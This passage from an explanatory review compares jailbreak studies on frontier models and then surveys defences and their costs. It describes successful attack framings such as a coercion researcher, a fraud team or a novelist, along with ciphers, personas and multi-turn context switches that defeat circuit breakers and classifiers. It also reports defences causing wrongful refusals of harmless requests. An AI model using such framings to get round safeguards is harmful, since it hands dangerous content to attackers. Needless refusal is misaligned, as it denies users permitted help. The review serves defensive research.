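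TAP on Fable 5.1 had the highest share, but its first judge wasn't necessarily more accurate. The attacker model scored its own attempts in that campaign and may have flagged fewer doubtful cases. The panel saw only the replies that the first judge had flagged, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% of 46,956 | 0.04% of 46,956 | not run |
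| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% of 7,826 | 0.4% of 7,826 | 7.6% of 7,826 |
| PAIR | 7.7% of 4,346 | 4.7% of 3,766 | not run |
| TAP | 8.5% of 7,826 | 5.0% of 7,826 | 8.8% of 7,826 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because an attempt with a static template is a single prompt, and each request got six of them, while an attempt with TAP is a whole search. The templates' 80 successes on Opus 4.8 broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, which is still far below TAP's 8.5%.

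These templates are well known, and Base64 has been in the jailbreak literature since 2023. Their failure is weak evidence that a newly invented cipher or a story written for one particular request would also fail. The fixed conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed still succeeded 17.5% of the time on Opus 4.7.

Changing the context still worked when an attacker model fitted the new context to the request. Franco's examples of framings that worked on Fable 5.1 include a researcher studying coercion, a compliance team modelling fraud and a novelist writing a violent scene. In a small sample from that model, about a fifth of the confirmed replies refused or lectured first, then supplied the content. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise. A search that aimed for an agreeing first phrase would have discarded these replies.

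### Did Fable 5.1 become easier to persuade?

Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, but Franco tested the newer model some months later with a different attacker model. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of Qwen3-32B that no longer refused requests, and Fable 5.1 with a similar version of Qwen3.8-27B.

Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success of persuasion and tree search (TAP) about equally, whereas TAP's rate less than doubled. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because persuasion depends on a single message while a tree search can recover from a weak first attempt, so an attacker that writes better may well help persuasion more. However, TAP's success on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker can't explain. The model itself therefore probably changed, but the size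 of the change is uncertain. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done this.

Coverage was also uneven. Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of the cost and never ran the static templates on it. On Fable 5, a software bug stopped PAIR after it had covered 27 of the 55 kinds of harm.

The models also differed in how often they replied. Across the persuasion and TAP attempts, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply 91% of the time, Fable 5 only 56% and Fable 5.1 76%. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's advantage against TAP came mostly from not answering. Persuasion's success rates among answered attempts still differed widely, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

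An empty reply protects against misuse as well as a refusal does, so the overall rates are the better guide to what an attacker can get. The rates among answered attempts are more useful for predicting what would happen if a developer made the model reply more often.

The ranking of the models depends partly on how many of the five judges must agree that a reply is harmful. Fable 5 was the most resistant at every threshold, but Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.8 only when at least three judges had to agree. The judges differed greatly in strictness, with GPT-6 Astra Pro calling 66.5% of flagged replies harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%.

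Average success rates also conceal wide variation by type of request. Persuasion and TAP together succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, with a 26.7% attack success rate, and Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, with 21.7%. On requests to develop software exploits, the rate was 21.9% for Opus 4.8 and zero for both Fable models.

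### The leaderboard result

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models using only fixed attacks, which did not change in response to the target's replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 building blocks for these attacks, including personas, stories, encodings and fabricated earlier turns. The researchers assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500.

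The 360 requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, with 72 in each of five domains. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as single combinations that work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept the combinations that worked on at least half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran only the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72.

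| Target model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Fixed attacks were therefore still effective in 2026. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The near-zero success rates for templates in Franco's study apply to two Claude models and to templates used one at a time.

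*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports the results as the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for the other two models, if such a jailbreak exists for them. The announcement calls the leaderboard a floor rather than a certificate of safety.

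Errors by the automated judges make the 75% threshold even harder to reach. When Timm and colleagues compared their judges with human labels for 600 replies, the judges counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. But the judges probably miss thin answers more often than full ones, so the effect on the strongest attacks should be smaller.

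### Why the studies disagree

RedDarwin's results look very different from either of these, with Ma and colleagues' coding agent succeeding on 80% to 100% of requests, depending on the model.

| | AI4I | RedDarwin | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 |
| Requests | 7,826, on many kinds of harm | 50 from StrongREJECT | 360, on weapons and cyberattacks |
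| Attacker | Published attacks, run with open models | Coding agent with evolved attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations |
| Prompts per request | From 1 to 96 | Up to 10 | 1 per combination, sometimes with a follow-up |
| A success is | Four of five judges agree | One judge gives the top grade to any reply | One combination works on 75% of a domain |

The results differ most on GPT-5.6 Sol, where Ma and colleagues succeeded on every request and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Both can be true because an attacker who can switch methods doesn't need a single method that works on every request. If ten attacks each work on 30% of requests, independently of one another, an attacker who tries all ten would succeed on about 97% of requests (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), even though none of the attacks is close to universal.

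This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent succeeded on all 50 requests to Sol within four queries each. The subject of the requests probably matters too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards tailored to its capabilities. FAR.AI tested mainly these areas. The StrongREJECT requests also include hate speech, disinformation and sexual content, where the same safeguards may be weaker. The attacks may also have worked better on Sol because it is related to Luna, one of the models used to develop them.

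Fixed attacks rarely or never worked on Fable 5, the only flagship model tested in both the AI4I and FAR.AI studies. Even TAP succeeded on only 0.6% of Franco's cybersecurity requests to that model.

The gap between Franco's single-digit rates and RedDarwin's 80–100% is harder to explain, because the two studies attacked different models. The number of queries can't account for it, since PAIR could use far more prompts per request than RedDarwin's ten and still succeeded on less than 8% of requests.

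The attacker is a better explanation. Ma and colleagues compared RedDarwin with TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and JailbreakSkill, using the same targets, requests, judge and limit of ten queries. On Sonnet 5 and Sol, RedDarwin succeeded on more requests with its first query than any of the others did with all ten. Franco ran TAP with a tree three levels deep instead of the usual ten, and used a fairly small open model as the attacker, so Franco's rates may underestimate what a stronger attack could do.

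Judging errors also explain some of the gap. In Ma and colleagues' human check, their judge marked about 5% to 9% of human-labelled failures as successes. If these errors were random, ten failed replies to the same request would produce at least one false success about half the time. The real effect must be smaller, because a flat refusal is easy to recognise. The agent also found an average of 2.6 different successful attacks per request, so most of the successes don't depend on a single verdict.

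Some of the test requests are not clearly harmful. Franco's include requests for medical, legal and financial advice, which a model can answer in full without the panel judging the answer harmful. Some of the StrongREJECT requests are also milder than they sound. One that Ma and colleagues print asks how to inject heroin safely, which needle exchanges explain as part of their work.

None of these three studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Results for earlier versions are a poor guide to how these two would do, since Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on most kinds of request but better on others.

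A shared test would remove some of these differences. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes published attacks from each of eight categories but keeps the selection secret. This makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks are good versions of the originals.

### How serious a jailbreak is

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. This became a practical problem in June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from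 using the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access.

When Anthropic restored access, it published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that it had developed with partner organisations. The scale covers cybersecurity and, as IT Brief New Zealand reports, runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Its four measures include how much capability an attacker gains and how broad a range of tasks this covers.

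On a scale that accounts for capability gain, a prompt that always produces a crude joke would rank below one that occasionally produces a working attack on a computer system. Such a rating also requires evidence about whether the model's answers are correct, which most jailbreak studies don't collect.

### The jailbreak tax

A model that agrees to help may still give a worse answer than it would to an ordinary question, a loss of accuracy called the jailbreak tax. Harmful requests are a poor way to measure this tax, because a vague reply could come from reluctance or inability. CipherChat partly separated the two by checking whether models could hold a conversation in each cipher at all.

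Souly and colleagues separated a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer in two ways. They sent jailbroken harmful requests to Dolphin, a model that answers such requests even without a jailbreak, and they applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most. This helps explain why successful attacks are overcounted, since a judge that checks only for willingness gives full marks to a model that agrees to help but can't.

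Jailbreaks can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that split a request into fragments and disguised the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

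Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax across several Claude models by applying 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. The average relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort.

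Part of the difference is in decoding. Suppose a model decodes a question with probability d, answers decoded questions correctly with probability a, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g. Its accuracy is then

d · a + (1 − d) · g.

In a hypothetical case where a model correctly answers 80% of the questions it decodes (a) and 25% of those it doesn't (g), it scores about 42% if it decodes 30% of the questions and about 77% if it decodes 95%. Real results follow the same pattern. In the GPQA transcripts of three Claude models, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and answer accuracy.

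Decoding the question doesn't remove all of the accuracy loss, because the model may also have to reason or reply in code. To estimate how much reasoning each set of questions needed, the researchers measured how much accuracy improved when the models could reason before answering. The gain was 1 percentage point on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly test recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. On average, the models lost 12.0% of their accuracy on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA when jailbroken.

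Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the jailbreak uses capacity that the model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then build up over several steps. They didn't test this explanation. For the three strongest models, the loss rose fairly consistently with the need for reasoning, but five sets of questions are too few to establish a pattern. For Haiku 4.5, the two were hardly related, probably because it often failed to decode the question.

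The tax also differs between kinds of jailbreak. Complex ciphers caused large losses in weaker models, and the loss shrank gradually as the models improved. For role play and injected instructions, the loss was in single digits from Sonnet 4 onwards, and GCG suffixes caused almost no loss on any model. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to cause larger losses. A reply in cipher is therefore the most likely of the three proxy goals to reduce the value of what the attacker gets, especially from a weaker model.

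Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful replies they counted were accurate. They argue that this matters little because jailbreaks stop reducing accuracy as models become more capable, and they cite Zhu and colleagues' results. That overstates the finding, because Opus 4.6 still lost noticeable accuracy on questions that require reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic biology task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety refusals lost an average of 40% of its performance under a selection of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may barely affect a strong model's recall of facts, but they can still greatly reduce its performance on long tasks.

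## Defences and what they cost

An attacker can always invent another cipher, character or story, so a developer who blocks each one separately will never catch up. If these attacks all suppress refusals through the same mechanism inside the model, one defence could cover them, and several teams have looked for such a mechanism.

### Whether different jailbreaks share a cause

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared a model's activations on harmful requests with and without a particular kind of jailbreak. They call the average difference a jailbreak vector. Subtracting it while the model answers should counteract that kind of jailbreak. They found that a vector from one class of jailbreak also made other classes less effective, even when the prompts had little similarity in meaning.

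The result shows that one intervention can counteract several kinds of jailbreak, but it doesn't prove that they have the same cause. A persona and a story could weaken a refusal for different reasons and still change the model's activations in a similar way by the time it begins its reply. Reversing that change would then work against both.

Ball and colleagues tested one candidate for the shared cause, that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. Effective jailbreaks did noticeably weaken the model's representation of harmfulness, but in an earlier version of the paper, Ball and colleagues reported that the size of this effect did not reliably match a jailbreak's success rate. One reason may be that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, as Chowdhury and colleagues found in role-play experiments. Ball and colleagues used small, older models and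 left out Base64 and the 13-letter shift, so their results may not extend to ciphers.

Jailbreaks that work on more than one model provide another kind of evidence. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each from 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then checked how much the two models' lists overlapped.

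The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, though it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. In one of three such pairs, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks transferred better in all three, even though the imitating model had never trained on the other's replies to harmful requests. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text, and not only gaps in safety training.

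The ICLR 2026 version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, also reports that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. It attributes this to personas using natural language, which models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on each model's quirks. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest probably could not read most of the ciphers. A cipher that works on a model able to decode it will fail on one that can't, however similar the two are otherwise.

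In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks that directly altered a language model's activations jailbroke the model they were made for but failed on others. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' results, because two models with similar representations can group the same prompts together but encode them along different directions. A defender would therefore probably have to compute a new jailbreak vector for every model.

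Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, propose a different common cause, which is that jailbreaks reduce the model's attention to the harmful request. Attention is the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. They measured attention to the harmful request as a share of what the request received without a jailbreak. During a GCG search on Gemma-2-9B, the median share fell from about 0.8 to 0.3, although the suffix stayed 60 tokens long. They saw similar drops with a method that refines jailbreak templates and with prompts containing many examples of compliance. They did not test ciphers, and the explanation seems less likely to hold there, because a model presumably has to attend closely to an encoded request to decode it.

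Each of these accounts may describe part of what happens. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports that a suffix's success on new requests depends on how far it moves activations away from the refusal direction, but it covers only suffixes. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, object to explaining all jailbreaks by the same few global directions and look for a separate explanation of each success. The evidence for a shared mechanism is reasonably good for jailbreaks in ordinary language but mostly missing for ciphers.

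### Training on disguised requests

The most direct defence is to add encoded and role-played requests, paired with refusals, to the safety training data. This seems to work for disguises the training covers. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play attacks is one example, and GPT-4o's resistance to Base64, which it could read, is probably another.

Training a model to resist one attack gives much weaker protection against new disguises. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of the open model Mistral-7B, one with ordinary refusal training and one also trained to resist GCG attacks. GCG succeeded on 89% of requests to the first and 8% to the second. PAIR, which uses readable prompts, succeeded on 70% and 60%.

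Another defence is to have the model work out what a request means before deciding whether to answer. If a model decodes a cipher in its reasoning, it can judge the plain-English version, which safety training is more likely to cover. MetaCipher's failures on commercial models fit this idea, since most were refusals rather than wrong decodings. But that experiment didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

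This defence works only if the model decodes the message correctly, and the extra reasoning takes time and tokens. It also helps less when the attack hides the request in a context, because a conversation about a faulty label printer is already in plain English and there is nothing to decode. The model has to detect that the last step of the repair is the request it would normally refuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B reasons before it answers, yet ContextualJailbreak eventually succeeded against it on most requests.

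### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, the defence in the earlier dispute over target phrases, respond to the harmful content itself, so in principle it doesn't matter whether the request is made plainly or through a persona or fictional scene.

Zou and colleagues fine-tune the model on two sets of examples. One contains harmful replies, often without the requests that led to them, so that the model learns to react to the content itself. The other contains ordinary conversations and some correct refusals. The training compares the new model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. Write r for the original activations on an example and r′ for the new ones. On harmful replies, the loss is

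max(0, cos(r, r′)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising it turns the new activations away from the ones that the original model used to write the harmful text. On ordinary conversations, the loss is the distance between r and r′, so training keeps those activations where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. When the finished model starts to write something harmful, its activations no longer support a coherent continuation, and the reply breaks down or turns into a refusal.

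The table gives success rates on Llama-3-8B, as shares of HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Refusal training only | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Translation into other languages | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Agreeing phrase written into the reply | 84.9% | 3.3% |

The last row is the best evidence that the defence acts on content. The agreeing phrase bypasses the usual refusal, but the circuit breakers still stopped most of the harmful text that would have followed. The model's scores on standard capability tests fell by less than 1%.

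None of the attacks used a cipher. A harmful reply in cipher consists of quite different tokens from the same reply in plain English, and its activations may not resemble those in the training examples closely enough to trigger the defence. The choice of examples mattered even in plain English. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted requests in that category best and did worse on less closely related categories.

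Zou and colleagues limit their claims about circuit breakers to single requests, and the defence is much weaker over a whole conversation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) report that automated attacks that tried to lead the defended Llama-3 model gradually towards a harmful answer succeeded 54.2% of the time, as judged by a model. By the end of the conversations they examined in detail, the defended model's activations on its harmful reply were closer to those for harmless text. Circuit breakers respond to harmful activations, so they have little to respond to in that case, and a context switch can defeat them in much the same way as it defeats a refusal.

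### Keeping the model near its default persona

Persona jailbreaks move a model's activations away from those of its default assistant, and Lu and colleagues tried to limit that movement. They took the average activation of the default assistant and subtracted the average for the characters the model had played. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

They first added this direction to the model's activations throughout each reply. Persona jailbreaks then produced fewer harmful replies, and the models usually still answered the question, but harmlessly, instead of refusing. But this method also changes replies that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation is too far from the assistant:

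h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation extends along that axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the model is speaking as a pirate and its activation extends 2 along the axis, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the value to 5. If the value is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

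Lu and colleagues set τ close to the default assistant's typical value and applied the cap at every token in 8 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80. With the best settings, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to 1,100 persona jailbreaks, and their overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers chose these settings using the same jailbreaks, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones. Most of the jailbreaks had worked without the cap, so roughly a quarter to a third probably still worked with it.

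The cap doesn't necessarily end the role play. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. With the cap, Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused to answer the user's questions or steered the user towards legal alternatives.

This defence is likely to be less effective against technical contexts. Lu and colleagues found that coding questions and practical how-to requests kept the models close to their default persona, so the cap may have little movement to correct in conversations like ContextualJailbreak's troubleshooting sessions. Ciphers could pose the same problem, because translating a code is also a bounded technical task, but Lu and colleagues tested neither kind of attack. They also did not test reasoning models or any of the most capable models of the time.

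### Why a classifier needs both sides of the exchange

Angell and colleagues argue that developers should rely more on safeguards outside the model, because they can check and update these separately. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are additional models that screen conversations. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and block. The 2025 version had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Cunningham and colleagues published its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. The classifiers in that study cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

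The 2025 design was vulnerable because its second classifier received the reply without the request. Suppose the secret-word model has two such classifiers, and a user sets up a game that replaces each flower's name with a piece of furniture, such as "wardrobe" for marigold. If the model's reply mentions a wardrobe, the second classifier has no basis for blocking it, because the information needed to interpret it is in the request. Many ciphers don't cause this problem. Base64, for instance, has a fixed rule, so a classifier can learn to read it without context.

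The request classifier could miss a harmful request that was scattered in pieces through an otherwise harmless text, because no piece was harmful alone.

Cunningham and colleagues addressed both problems with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. It first checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of tokens in the reply in the context of everything before it, and it can stop the reply at any point. A substitution like "wardrobe" is easier to detect next to the rules of the game, and scattered requests are easier to detect once the model starts to put the pieces together.

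To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid people to attack them. They looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 queries (1.9 per 100,000) and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000 (0.9 per 100,000). Two vulnerabilities are too few to establish the size of the improvement. At the older design's rate, attackers would find about four in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The classifiers also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this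 to have mattered much.

Attackers also took longer to beat the new design. Four methods worked on all eight questions against the older classifiers, taking an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. One method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

### Checking every conversation cheaply

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced. Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that uses less compute. In this cascade, a classifier about a third the size checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them.

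Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because each one only leads to a second check. This stage sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that. With newer underlying models and other improvements, the whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the original exchange classifier.

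Attackers in the paid programme made 569,000 queries and found five serious vulnerabilities in the cascade, but none of their methods worked on all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Researchers have since reported automated attacks that evade classifiers in deployed systems.

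The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which needs no separate language model because it reuses activations the guarded model already computes. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

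A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the system averages scores over neighbouring tokens. In training, the average covers 16 tokens. Suppose a positive score means "harmful", and a chemist's harmless question scores 8 on one token and −1 on the other fifteen. The average is (8 − 15)/16, or about −0.4, so the probe raises no alarm. A reply that scores 2 on every token does raise one. In deployment, the system uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

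Training the probe raised another problem, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless question about fertiliser, with only one later turning to explosives. Ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, since it is labelled "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by e^z, where z is its averaged score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Scoring the opening as harmless then adds almost nothing to the loss, and training focuses on the tokens where the harm appears. A confident false alarm still adds a lot to the loss.

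Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of missed attacks, and using both worked best. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe performed nearly as well as the larger classifier. The probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

In the production system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For that traffic, the final score is a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The table compares all four systems, including the computing power each uses relative to the oldest.

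| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate. This combined result is better evidence in favour of judging the exchange as a whole than any one row of the table, but the counts are too small to rank the newer systems against one another. The saving in computation is much clearer, since the final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone.

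### Computing costs and wrongful refusals

With these savings, the computation required is no longer a strong argument against screening. Circuit breakers add no computation after training, and capping adds only a few simple operations per layer. Reasoning about each request probably takes the most computation of these defences, because the model has to generate extra tokens.

Wrongful refusals are harder to assess. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the 2025 system. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new design accounts for little of that improvement. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems developed just before it.

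A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000. Some of those refusals will have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower. However, the average covers all traffic, and most users never ask about anything close to weapons. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the flags fell on those, the system would refuse 5% of them. This example is hypothetical, but the paper reports that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A flag also blocks the rest of the reply, so a chemist could lose an answer halfway through.

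Circuit breakers had a more noticeable effect. Zou and colleagues found that the refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B. Llama-3 refused about 40 more conversations per 1,000, even though its capability scores hardly changed. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because they include the model's own refusals and cover every kind of harm.

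None of these evaluations gives separate refusal rates for fiction, role play or encoding, the ordinary uses these defences seem most likely to affect. Programmers often ask models to decode Base64 or explain a cipher. A developer could stop most cipher attacks by refusing all encoded text, but the model would then refuse these requests too. Training against role play carries a similar risk, as Claude v1.3's overly broad refusals showed.

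Capping could affect writers without causing any refusals. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular voice were among the ordinary messages that moved models furthest from the default assistant. The cap would move the model back toward that default in those cases, so it might comply but write blander prose. Their four capability tests would not have detected this, because none measures creative writing.

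A classifier that checks the reply can block only the dangerous passage in a thriller. Extending such classifiers from weapons to fraud, harassment or manipulation would be harder, because a convincing scene about a con artist may have to include what the con artist says, and those words could work just as well on a real victim.
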